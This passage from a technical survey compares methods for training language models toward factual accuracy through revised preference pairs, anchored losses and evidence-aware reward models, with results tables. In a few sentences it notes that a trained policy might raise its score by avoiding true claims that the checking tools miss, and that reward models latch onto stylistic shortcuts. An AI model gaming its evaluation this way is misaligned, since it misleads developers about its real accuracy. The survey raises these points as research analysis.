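The policy itself rewrites the passage using FENCE's critique, then continues from the corrected text, as in EVER. In the Thompson example, it goes on to his signing by the Houston Oilers. FENCE limits corrections to three false claims in each of the first three passages, so a long biography could keep many of its errors.

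The test for unfamiliar facts is crude because Xie and colleagues ask the policy about the false claim, when the risk is that it does not know the correction. A policy that wrongly believes Thompson's birthday is April 17 may answer "true", and the system will then insert January 17, a date the policy may never have learned. Confident mistakes are therefore the most likely to bring unfamiliar facts into the training texts. Gekhman and colleagues' method would look for the right date among 170 answers, which is a better test but takes far more computation. Xie and colleagues do not report how often their single question identifies facts the policy lacks.

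### Scoring before pairing

FENCE scores both the originals and the revised versions by the share of their claims that it judges factual, then uses the scores to choose the preferred and rejected texts. Unlike in EVER, an original can be preferred over a revised version.

For each prompt, there are N originals and N revised versions. The k highest-scoring texts count as preferred, and each forms a pair with every text that scores lower. Xie and colleagues give the number of pairs as

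$$\binom{2N}{2} - \binom{2N-k}{2}$$

which is all possible pairs minus those without a preferred text. With five originals, five revised versions and three preferred texts, it comes to 45 − 21 = 24. In 21 of these pairs, one of the best three texts faces one of the other seven, and the remaining three pairs rank the best three against each other. The 400 people in the training set therefore yield at most 9,600 pairs, or fewer if there are ties. The policy first learns to imitate the preferred texts and then trains on the pairs with DPO.

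Scoring identifies a bad rewrite only if the verifier detects the error, which is less likely when FENCE itself caused the error by misinterpreting a document.

### What each step adds

Xie and colleagues tested the trained models on biographies of 100 people who were not in the training set. They point out that EVER's developers had used the same prompts for training and testing. The table shows the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims per biography for Llama 3 8B Chat, and the percentage of claims that were supported.

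| Training | Verifier during training | Supported / unsupported | Percentage supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 / 17.2 | 50.96 |
| EVER's pairs | Untrained Llama 3 8B | 20.3 / 15.2 | 57.18 |
| FactTune's pairs | Untrained Llama 3 8B | 18.8 / 13.3 | 58.45 |
| Imitating the best original | FENCE | 21.2 / 16.5 | 56.26 |
| Rewriting alone (EVER's pairs) | FENCE | 20.7 / 14.4 | 58.91 |
| Scoring alone (FactTune's pairs) | FENCE | 20.1 / 12.9 | 60.89 |
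| Rewriting and scoring | FENCE | 20.0 / 11.1 | 64.37 |
| Rewriting, scoring and deletion | FENCE | 20.4 / 10.8 | 65.41 |

The full method gained 14.5 points over the untrained model and beat FactTune by 7.0. Part of that lead comes from the verifier. Using FENCE as the verifier instead of the untrained model improved the results from EVER's pairs by 1.7 points and from FactTune's by 2.4. The remaining 4.5-point lead over FactTune comes from the rest of the procedure.

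Scoring the policy's own answers with FENCE improved results by 9.9 points, and scoring revised versions as well added another 3.5. This is better evidence for rewriting than EVER's experiment, because the verifier and tools stayed the same and the revised versions had to score well to be used. It also suggests that rewriting works best as a way to supply better candidates for scoring, since rewriting alone did worse than scoring alone.

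Deletion, the step that addresses the objection about unfamiliar facts, added only 1.0 point, and the two versions compared used different numbers of preferred texts. When both used one, three or five preferred texts, deletion added 1.0, 1.3 and 0.8 points respectively. These gains are consistent but small, they were measured on only 100 biographies, and Xie and colleagues give no margins of error. The result agrees with the small gap that Gong and colleagues found for biographies. It may also understate the value of keeping unfamiliar facts out, because many of them could still pass the test.

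The model trained on texts with some claims deleted produced slightly more supported claims per biography, and slightly fewer unsupported ones, than the version that always corrected claims instead of deleting them. Deleting claims from the training texts did not make the trained model say less.

Llama 2 7B Chat improved by a similar amount, from 38.6% to 55.4%. Its biographies contained about as many supported claims as before and half as many unsupported ones.

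More rounds of rewriting kept making the preferred training texts more accurate, but the trained model's results levelled off after the third round. EVER's experiment showed similar diminishing returns.

### Saying less about obscure people

After training, the model refused more questions about obscure people and almost none about famous ones. It also wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones.

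Writing fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones can raise the overall percentage by itself, because the table pools claims from all biographies. Suppose a model writes 30 claims about an obscure person, 20% of them true, and 30 about a famous person, 80% of them true. Half of its claims are true. If it instead writes 10 claims about the obscure person and 50 about the famous one, with the same accuracy for each, 70% are true. Such a shift cannot explain all of FENCE's gain, because the share of supported claims rose in every group, from very obscure to very well-known people. It also rose for every type of claim the researchers examined, such as education, awards and family, and rose most where the model had been weakest.

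Whether the refusals are an improvement depends on how many correct answers they replace. In Gekhman and colleagues' short-answer test, training the model to say "I don't know" to unknown facts raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions. That works out to correct answers on about 36% of all questions, fewer than before. A user who can check doubtful answers might prefer the model that guesses.

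### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all the detailed results concern biographies. The other test was TruthfulQA, where FENCE raised Llama 3 8B Chat's share of true and informative answers from 58.9% to 67.1%, compared with 64.6% for FactTune. The models had trained on 114 questions from the same set, three from each category, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method carries over to new kinds of task.

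The evaluation also reused much of the training pipeline. Llama 3 70B split the test biographies into claims, and the same three tools supplied the documents. If those tools tend to miss evidence about certain people, a policy could raise its score by learning to avoid true claims about them. Human checkers could determine how much of the gain is real, as they partly did for FactTune, but Xie and colleagues report no such check of the finished biographies.

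They also stopped at DPO and trained no reward model on their pairs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues give some idea of what might happen if someone did. They trained two reward models to predict scores based on the numbers of true and false claims in a text. The first learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which contained true details that the smaller Llama 2 7B reward model could not identify as true, and it came to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. The second learned from Llama 2 7B's own texts, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and did not overrate them. Reinforcement learning against the first reward model produced biographies in which 53% of claims were true, compared with 64% for the second and 47% without reinforcement learning.

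Revised answers full of facts from documents resemble the GPT-3.5 texts. If a reviser adds unfamiliar details and the revised answer is labelled as better, a reward model may learn to reward details it cannot assess. Replacing one unfamiliar date with another should do less harm, because both texts then contain an unfamiliar date. Deleting the date would push the reward model towards caution, and in Kang, Wallace and colleagues' experiments, erring towards caution was safer.

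## Keeping the two texts alike except for the facts: CLAIR

A model trained on pairs made by revision can learn much besides facts. A reviser may lengthen an answer, soften its claims or reword it in its own style, and the "chosen" label applies to all these changes. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) points out that preference training picks up any feature that differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, even one unrelated to content. Length is the best-known example, and revising against evidence adds others, such as EVER's "not sure" warnings.

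Take three invented pairs about Karen Lindholt:

| Original (rejected) | Revised version (chosen) |
|---|---|
| Lindholt was born in 1871. | According to available records, Lindholt was born in 1881. |
| She taught in Oslo. | According to available records, she taught in Copenhagen. |
| She discovered forty mosses. | According to available records, she discovered four mosses. |

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to any text containing "according to" and 0 to any other. It ranks all three pairs correctly, with a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13 for each, without comparing any dates, places or numbers. But it also scores "According to available records, Lindholt died in 1890" above "Lindholt died in 1931", even if the second is true. A rule that always prefers the longer text would make the same mistake. More pairs from the same reviser would fit both rules, so they would not expose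 either one.

If the reviser changes only 1871 to 1881, both rules give a tie. The reward model can then lower its loss only by scoring the two years differently.

### CLAIR and its four datasets

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether training on pairs of similar texts produces better models. In their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), the policy writes an answer and a stronger model improves it with as few changes as possible. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser. They prompted the reviser to act as a teacher correcting a student, copy whatever needed no correction, and avoid any hint that the text was a revision.

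CLAIR uses no retrieved evidence and no verifier, so GPT-4 Turbo relies on its own knowledge. The prompt asks for an answer that is clearer and more engaging as well as more correct, so the answers in each pair still differ in both style and facts, though less than two separately written answers would.

In one example, a user's table lists five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer gives the Paris count as two in one line and three in the next. GPT-4 Turbo's revision corrects the first number and keeps the outline, but it also adds praise of Paris as a culinary capital and cuts Llama's closing question.

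For comparison, the researchers built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts, taken from the public UltraFeedback collection. Word overlap is the number of distinct words (strictly, tokens) that appear in both texts, as a percentage of those that appear in either. The last column gives the average Levenshtein distance, the edit count that RARR's preservation score also uses.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Word overlap | Character edits |
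|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama answers, according to GPT-4 Turbo | The other one | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better-rated of two answers by other models | The other one | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, written from scratch | Llama's answer | 24.35 | 1,607 |

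About 29,000 CLAIR pairs remained after filtering removed revisions that changed the length too much. The two texts in each pair are the most alike by both measures, but only slightly more alike than in the on-policy pairs. An average of 1,108 character edits is also not minimal, given that RARR allowed at most 50 characters per edit.

Stronger Preferred is the most useful comparison because its chosen answers, like CLAIR's, come from GPT-4 Turbo. Learning from that strong model therefore can't by itself explain a difference in results between the two.

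### Anchored preference optimization

The chosen answer in a preference pair is better than the rejected one but isn't necessarily good. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the policy already writes answers worth 9. Making the chosen answers more likely would then make the policy worse. This was a risk with the off-policy dataset, where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the chosen answers. It could also happen with revised answers if the reviser makes good answers worse.

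DPO offers no control over this because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a family of losses that also specify whether each answer should become more or less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested two, which use the drift d and the strength β from DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, d(x,y_{\text{chosen}})\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, d(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

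$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\beta\, d(x,y_{\text{chosen}})\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\, d(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - \beta\, d(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

APO-zero makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, which suits chosen answers that are better than the policy's own. APO-down makes both less likely but lowers the rejected answer's likelihood more, which suits chosen answers that are worse than the policy's own.

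Both losses separate the two outcomes for the Lindholt pair that DPO scored equally (again at β = 0.1).

| Change in log-probability, revised / original | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 / −10 | 0.20 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| −5 / −20 | 0.20 | −0.26 | −0.44 |

A lower loss is better, so APO-zero favours the first outcome and APO-down the second.

### Results on the four datasets

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before training, 17 points below GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers trained it for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass. The table shows the gain in points at the best pass and averaged over all passes, for two versions of the test with different questions. "Imitation" means fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

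| Dataset | Best training method | June 2024 questions: best / average | August 2024 questions: best / average | DPO, June: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 / +2.93 | +5.95 / +4.39 | +0.55 |
| On-policy judge | APO-zero | +4.65 / +0.02 | +5.35 / +2.19 | +4.00 |
| Off-policy judge | APO-down | +2.70 / +0.64 | +4.80 / +3.52 | +1.10 |
| Stronger Preferred | Imitation | +2.45 / +0.49 | +5.05 / +2.73 | −5.00 |

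The 7.65-point gain closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. On the June questions, training Llama on Stronger Preferred made it worse with every preference method, even at the best pass. This is good evidence that a strong model's answers are not enough and that how the two answers in a pair differ matters.

The headline gain is less certain. It is the best of 18 results, measured on the same questions used to choose the best pass. On the August questions, CLAIR's lead over the on-policy pairs shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the best method for each gained 7.63 points with on-policy pairs and 5.08 with CLAIR.

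The results also depended heavily on the loss. On the June questions, training on the same CLAIR pairs raised the score by 7.65 points with APO-zero and by at most 0.55 with DPO, and lowered it by at least 1.05 with APO-down. EVER and FENCE used DPO, so a different loss might have changed their results.

The effect on factual knowledge was mixed. The best CLAIR model's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2% on the 267 trivia questions, a larger gain than the best model from any other dataset made. On 231 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, its score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not measure the factual precision of longer answers.

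### Cancelling out style

Yamamoto and Kawahara try to cancel the effect of style instead of making the texts more alike. Their pairs use a reference answer as the chosen text and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. The policy had already trained on documents about the subject, so about two thirds of its answers were correct in one dataset and 85% in the other. Standard DPO makes even the correct answers less likely, just because their wording differs from the reference.

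Dropping such pairs would leave the style difference in the others, so style-debiased DPO reverses them. A judge model scores how well the policy's answer agrees with the facts, from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the reference stays the chosen answer. Otherwise, the two swap places. If p is the share of pairs with a factual error, the reversed pairs get the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose two pairs out of five contain an error, so that p is 0.4 and w is 2/3. The two ordinary pairs pull the policy towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs pull it back with a total strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2. These pulls cancel, leaving the factual difference. They cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if style differs in the same way in every pair.

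One test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles, which the model had to answer from memory. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 56.21% after training on synthetic text about the articles. Standard DPO then reached 56.01%, and style-debiased DPO reached 59.17% at the same learning rate. SamPO, a method that removes only the effect of length, reached 57.32%, which suggests that length was part of the problem. Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.55% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

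Yamamoto and Kawahara credit the reversal, since accuracy was only 55.82% without it. But that version used a higher learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.61%. A fairer estimate of the reversal's effect is therefore about 0.8 points, and the version without reversal also had fewer training pairs.

The second test, AToKE, gave a much clearer result. It contains facts that changed over time, and the policy has to give the one that was true in a particular period. Accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after standard DPO and 98.2% after style-debiased DPO. Two other base models showed the same pattern. Each result comes from a single run, and gpt-5-mini both judged the training pairs and graded the answers.

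This approach might also work for revised answers. A developer could have the reviser reword some answers that were already correct and mark the originals as chosen, so that the chosen answer would not always be in the reviser's style. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test this.

### Changing only the verdict: EAVer

Some tasks allow pairs that differ only in the decision. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to train a verifier, a model that splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on the doubtful ones, takes notes and labels each claim supported or unsupported. The researchers looked for cases where the verifier had found enough evidence but still chose the wrong label. They copied its entire output, corrected only the wrong labels and marked the corrected copy as chosen.

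In 405 of the 794 pairs, the verifier had accepted an unsupported claim, and in the other 389 it had rejected a supported one. If all the pairs had corrected the same kind of error, the model could have done well just by preferring one label.

The training loss counts only the words that state a verdict. It replaces the usual drift with

$$d_{\text{verdict}}(x,y) = \sum_t m_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

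where y_t is the word fragment at position t, y_{<t} is everything before it, and m_t is 1 for a verdict and 0 for anything else. This also removes the slight effect that identical words after a corrected label would otherwise have on the loss.

After this training, a verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B wrongly accepted 34.16% of unsupported claims, down from 38.51%. Its macro-F1, which weights the supported and unsupported labels equally, rose from 71.77 to 72.31. Two other models also accepted fewer unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues don't compare this training with standard DPO on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much the special loss contributed.

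Ordinary answers are harder to edit this way, because an early error can snowball into later sentences.

### Similar summaries need reliable labels

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, get similar texts without a reviser. They use beam search, which keeps several likely versions of a text while the model writes, and pair the most likely summary with a close alternative. Two automatic measures score both summaries against the source document. The researchers discard the 27 to 37% of pairs that the measures rank differently and train the model on the rest with DPO.

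The table shows results for BART, a small summarization model, on news articles. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports a summary. BART scored 61.9 before this training. The last column comes from an earlier method that always prefers the most likely summary without checking it.

| Alternative summary | Similarity within pairs | AlignScore, checked labels | AlignScore, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
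| Second most likely in beam search | 94.0 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Most likely word at each step | 82.6 | 86.1 | 36.3 |
| Random sampling | 34.9 | 72.0 | 66.4 |

Similar pairs worked much better than dissimilar ones when the labels were checked, but barely helped or did serious harm when the labels came from the fixed rule. This makes sense because if two texts differ mainly in one fact, a wrong label teaches the wrong fact. Pairs made by revision are usually labeled by a fixed rule too, so the reviser's accuracy matters more when the two texts are more similar.

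However, besides being less similar to the better summaries, the randomly sampled ones were far less accurate, which may have made them too easy for the model to tell apart. The gains on news articles were much smaller for newer models, at 2.6 points for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.7 for a small DeepSeek model. In seven of eight comparisons of overall quality, GPT-4o mini preferred the summaries written before this training, often because they contained more detail.

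### Revising marked passages

People can also mark what needs changing and leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark passages they disliked and tick the reasons, which ranged from factual errors to wordiness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then rewrote its own answers, fixing one marked passage at a time. The 277 answers produced 1,303 of these single-passage rewrites. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark passages in two answers and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds to choose without marking.

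The researchers trained the model on different kinds of pairs and compared the results using Elo scores, a rating system from chess.

| Pairs | Number | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
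| Each step and the next, random selection | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each step and the next, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

On the standard Elo scale, a score of 1634 against 1465 means the higher scorer wins about 73% of comparisons. Revised pairs were therefore clearly better than ranked ones. Limiting each pair to one change made no clear difference, since the scores for stepwise pairs and finished rewrites were within the margin of error. With GPT-4 as judge, a single edit to the first marked passage did much worse than a finished rewrite, so a pair can also contain too little correction.

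### Who should write the revision

A stronger outside model may find more errors, but its wording can be hard for the policy to learn. Llama initially gave CLAIR's revised answers low probabilities, and after training it still gave higher probabilities to its own rejected answers.

Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, compared the two options for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. Either GPT-4V or LLaVA itself corrected LLaVA's descriptions. In a sample of 200, LLaVA assigned its own corrections about the same likelihood as its original texts, and assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower likelihood. The researchers then trained LLaVA with DPO on 5,200 pairs of each kind.

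| | Before training | GPT-4V's corrections | LLaVA's own corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that mention an absent object | 51.4% | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| Share of mentioned objects that are absent | 14.8% | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| Descriptions with a hallucination, second test | 32.5% | 31.7% | 12.6% |

The difference is large, but it may not be due only to which model wrote the texts. Two object detectors and two larger vision-language models identified errors for LLaVA to correct, then checked its corrections. LLaVA had up to three attempts, and corrections that still failed were discarded. Lim and colleagues describe no such rechecking of GPT-4V's texts, which may therefore have contained more errors.

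The model trained on its own corrections also mentioned a smaller share of the relevant objects on the second test, down from 50.5% to 40.8%. On a general test of image understanding, the score of a larger version of LLaVA trained in the same way fell from 1,528 to 1,364.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got good results with an outside reviser, but they did not test Llama's own revisions. A fair comparison would give both revisers the same evidence and check their texts in the same way. Until someone runs that comparison, it seems sensible to let an outside verifier find the error and supply the fact, and let the policy write the correction, much as FENCE does. But a weak policy will fail at some corrections, and if the developer discards those, the training data may leave out the hardest errors.

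### What small edits cannot repair

Suppose a user asks why Karen Lindholt gave up botany for medicine, which she never did, and the policy gives three reasons. A reviser can replace each reason with a true statement about her, but the answer will still imply that she changed careers. The correct answer, that she remained a botanist, shares hardly any words with the original. A limit on edit size would rule out this correction, and CLAIR's filter might remove it for being too short.

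Correcting only part of an argument causes similar trouble, as RARR's contradictory answer about Homer Simpson showed. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that some of their half-revised answers were worse than the originals because their style or aims were no longer consistent. If so, training on each step would sometimes teach the model to prefer the worse text.

Very similar pairs can also make training unstable. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on their stepwise pairs sometimes caused the model's output to break down completely. For all the revised pairs, APO-down worked best in their validation tests, even though it makes the chosen answer less likely and had failed on CLAIR's pairs. Researchers therefore still have to find the best loss for revised answers by trial.

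## Reward models trained on evidence-based pairs

EVER, FENCE and CLAIR all trained the policy directly on their pairs. A separate reward model takes more work to build, but it can score answers outside those pairs. A developer can use it throughout training to score whatever the policy currently writes, whereas standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs. A developer can also have a finished model write several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, as WebGPT did.

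A limited search found no published system that retrieves evidence, rewrites an answer to fit it, and trains a reward model to prefer the revised version to the original. Zheng and colleagues made pairs of nearly this form for EAVer but used them to train a verifier. Researchers who have trained reward models with evidence got their data in other ways, for instance by corrupting good answers.

### The Axiomatic Preference Model

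Ordinary reward models learn which answer people chose but not why. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to supply the reason by using fixed rules, which they call axioms, to make pairs of answers. Each rule follows from a principle and determines in advance which answer is better.

| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
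|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | One with more upvotes on the question site Stack Exchange | One with fewer |
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, written with retrieved passages | ChatGPT's answer, written from memory |
| Truthfulness | Either of those two answers | A corrupted copy of the one written with passages |
| Relevant evidence | ChatGPT's answer, written with relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer, written only from irrelevant ones |
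| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two most upvoted answers | One with fewer upvotes than both |

For the truthfulness rule, ChatGPT reverses the revision procedure by adding errors to a good answer. It lists the answer's claims, corrupts some of them by inverting their meaning, changing a number or substituting a related concept, and then rewrites the answer to fit the corrupted claims. In one example, the original answer gave "it takes one to know one" as the English equivalent of a saying about iron, and ChatGPT changed the last word to "none".

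The main model has about 220 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It reads a question and an answer, with or without evidence passages, and returns one score. Its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

so a pair stops affecting the model once the gap between the two scores reaches the margin λ. For answers written by people, λ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their upvotes. An answer with 100 upvotes therefore has to score 1 point above an answer with 10. For pairs with answers by ChatGPT, λ is 0.25.

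A margin could also suit revised answers, since the Bradley-Terry loss never stops pushing the two scores apart.

### Checking the rules against people

Rosset and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare the answers in samples of each kind of pair, considering all the principles together. The table shows how often the people and GPT-4 each chose the answer ranked higher by the rule.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | People | GPT-4 |
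|---|---|---|---|
| Written with passages | Written from memory | 57.4% | 71.2% |
| Written with passages | Corrupted | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| Written from memory | Corrupted | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| Most upvoted human answer | Corrupted | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Relevant passages | Irrelevant passages | 89.0% | 91.6% |

The researchers removed every type of pair for which people agreed with the rule less than 70% of the time. This excluded pairs that directly compared an answer written with passages to one written from memory. They suspect ChatGPT could already answer most of these questions without the passages. Access to documents therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, and labels based only on how a text was produced need checking.

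People also preferred the corrupted answer to its source about a quarter of the time. Some corruptions may have been harmless, but the result fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that people miss many factual errors.

For the main test, people compared answers to 500 difficult research questions, such as how ocean warming affects marine reproduction. The answers came from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, sometimes with web search. At least three people judged each pair. The table shows how often versions of the 220-million-parameter model agreed with the majority, as the researchers added more rules.

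| Training pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 38.3% |
| Plus relevance | 34.2% |
| Plus groundedness | 56.5% |
| Plus truthfulness and relevant evidence | 65.9% |
| Plus thoroughness | 66.8% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 65.4% |

The small model matched GPT-4 even though it scored each answer alone, while GPT-4 could compare the answers side by side. The small model's lead is too small to mean much, however. GPT-4 rated 8.9% of the pairs as ties, and if those ties were counted as disagreements, giving half credit for them would raise GPT-4's agreement rate to about 70%.

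The gain from the corrupted answers is hard to isolate because the table adds them in the same step as the pairs about relevant evidence. A separate ranking of answers to the same questions suggests that the corrupted answers contributed little alone. A reward model trained on the rules up to truthfulness ranked answers by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, above GPT-4's. With the pairs about relevant evidence added, the reward model ranked GPT-4's answers well ahead.

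The results were also weak on WebGPT's human comparisons, which were not in the training data. The finished small model agreed with people on 58.1% of those pairs, compared with 56.7% for always choosing the longer answer. Adding the corrupted answers had lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 55.4%. Rosset and colleagues did not use their reward model to train a policy, so its effect on a policy's accuracy is unknown.

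### Corrupting a true answer or correcting a false one

Corrupting a good answer is easier to control than correcting a flawed one. The developer knows which claims the model changed, so they don't need a verifier to find errors or a reviser to find the right facts. They can make pairs from any well-sourced text, even on subjects the policy has never written about.

The disadvantage of planting errors is that they may not resemble the policy's own. Suppose the policy tends to give Karen Lindholt's year of birth as 1871 instead of 1881. A corrupting model might change 1881 to 1981, which a reward model can reject because it conflicts with the other dates in the biography. Learning to reject 1981 does little to help the reward model choose between 1871 and 1881. Correcting the policy's answers produces pairs that contain its own errors, but only those the verifier detects.

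| | Corrupting a true answer | Correcting a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors come from | The model that plants them | The policy |
| How the label can be wrong | The original was already false, or the change was harmless | The reviser introduced an error or removed something useful |
| Errors that go missing | Ones the corrupting model doesn't think to plant | Ones the verifier doesn't detect |
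| Text with traces of editing | The rejected answer | The chosen answer |

The last row suggests a way to reduce style shortcuts. If the same model both corrupts and corrects answers, its typical wording appears in rejected answers as well as chosen ones. A reward model trained on a mixture of corrupted and corrected answers would then gain less by recognising that wording. None of the papers covered here tested this.

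*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, includes both planted and natural errors. Its factuality set has 475 questions, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some answers came from models responding normally, and others came from models told to insert subtle errors. The researchers kept an answer only if two language models gave the same verdict on it. If planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones, a reward model's accuracy on answers with planted errors will overstate how well it catches the policy's mistakes.

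Developers could combine the two methods by training a reward model first on corrupted answers and then on the policy's own corrected answers. Zhu and colleagues followed a similar order with CECOR, training it on planted errors before moving on to other false claims.

### Showing the reward model the documents

However a developer makes the pairs, the most important choice is probably whether to include the evidence in the reward model's input. Given only the question and the answer, the model has to judge a detail such as a date by what it learned in training or by how the text sounds. If the input also includes a relevant passage, the model can check the date against it.

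Facts stored in a reward model's weights seem to help it judge factuality. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes from Llama 3.1 and tested them without documents. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 74.3% on the factuality set, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 81.3%. The larger model presumably stores more facts, although it may also be better at detecting contradictions. Neither can have stored facts about events after its training.

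Adding passages to the input isn't enough, because the reward model can ignore them if the answer's style already predicts the label. *Prompt Generate Train (PGT)* (2023) proposes pairs designed to prevent this. For one question, take two passages, E and E′, and two answers, y and y′, each matching one passage. The reward model has to learn both of these orderings:

$$r(E, y) > r(E', y), \qquad r(E', y') > r(E', y)$$

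Suppose passage E gives Lindholt's year of birth as 1881 and passage E′ gives it as 1871. The answer "1881" should score higher with E than with E′, and it should score lower than "1871" with E′. A reward model that ignores the passage gives "1881" the same score with both passages, so it fails the first comparison regardless of what it learned about Lindholt in training.

Rosset and colleagues tested how passages affected their own reward models by scoring held-out answers with and without the passages they were based on. Each cell shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, first without the passages and then with them.

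| Reward model | Written with passages or from memory | Written from relevant or irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, rules up to truthfulness | 71.3% → 22.8% | 76.0% → 87.7% |
| Small model, all rules | 53.4% → 79.0% | 92.8% → 98.1% |
| Llama 7B, all rules | 74.3% → 72.1% | 90.3% → 97.1% |

The passages made the finished small model much better at the first comparison, but made an earlier version far worse than chance. A reward model apparently has to learn to use passages, and the pairs about relevant evidence seem to teach this. Llama 7B did about as well without passages on the first comparison, possibly because it knows more. These tests measure only whether the model prefers answers written with good evidence, not whether passages help it detect a particular false claim.

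A reward model that is given evidence can still miss problems that the evidence doesn't reveal. For example, the reward model that Menick and colleagues trained for GopherCite received only the quotation as evidence, so it could not detect when a quotation was taken out of context.

If the developer searches for documents separately for every answer, they have to search again each time the policy writes a new one. If they instead fetch documents once per question, the reward model can use them for every answer to that question, but an answer may contain claims those documents don't cover.

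*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines an ordinary reward model with separate checks of correctness. In tests on trivia and instruction-following, this combination chose better answers than the reward model alone. The researchers also used it to make preference pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with DPO.

### RAG-Reward

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means writing an answer with retrieved documents in the prompt. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for such answers in *RAG-Reward*. They trained it on 35,000 pairs covering question answering based on web pages, restaurant descriptions based on structured data, and news article summaries.

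For each prompt, the researchers took answers from two models chosen at random out of 12, without using a reviser. OpenAI's o3-mini then compared the answers on unsupported content, completeness, length and, for the web questions, references to the sources. The researchers told it to give the most weight to unsupported content and completeness. A longer or more complete answer could therefore rank above a better-supported one.

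On 300 pairs, human annotators agreed with o3-mini 81% of the time. The researchers also report that o3-mini confirmed its own judgement 97% of the time, but they had shown it that judgement before asking, so this is weak evidence of reliability.

Existing reward models did poorly on the new test. The best one agreed with o3-mini on 75.9% of the pairs, although many existing models score above 90% on general tests of chat, safety and reasoning. The new model exceeded 80%, a modest advantage given that it was trained on o3-mini's labels and tested on more of them. Because the two answers in each pair came from different models, it could also have learned to recognise the writing of stronger models.

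Zhang and colleagues then used the reward model to improve a policy with RAFT, a method that samples several answers, keeps the best-scoring ones and fine-tunes the policy on them, and they report notable gains. They describe their work as the first attempt to optimise RAG with reward modelling and RLHF, but WebGPT and GopherCite had already done this using human choices.

### Rewriting answers to teach a reward model about sources

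Zhao, Hao and colleagues (October 2026) come closest to the full procedure in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They retrieved documents, rewrote answers to contain particular faults or none, and trained a reward model to identify the faults. They did not pair each original answer with a revised version.

Their method, CSEG, asks up to six questions about an answer's main claim:

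1. Does it cite a relevant document that exists?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Did those documents get the information from independent origins?
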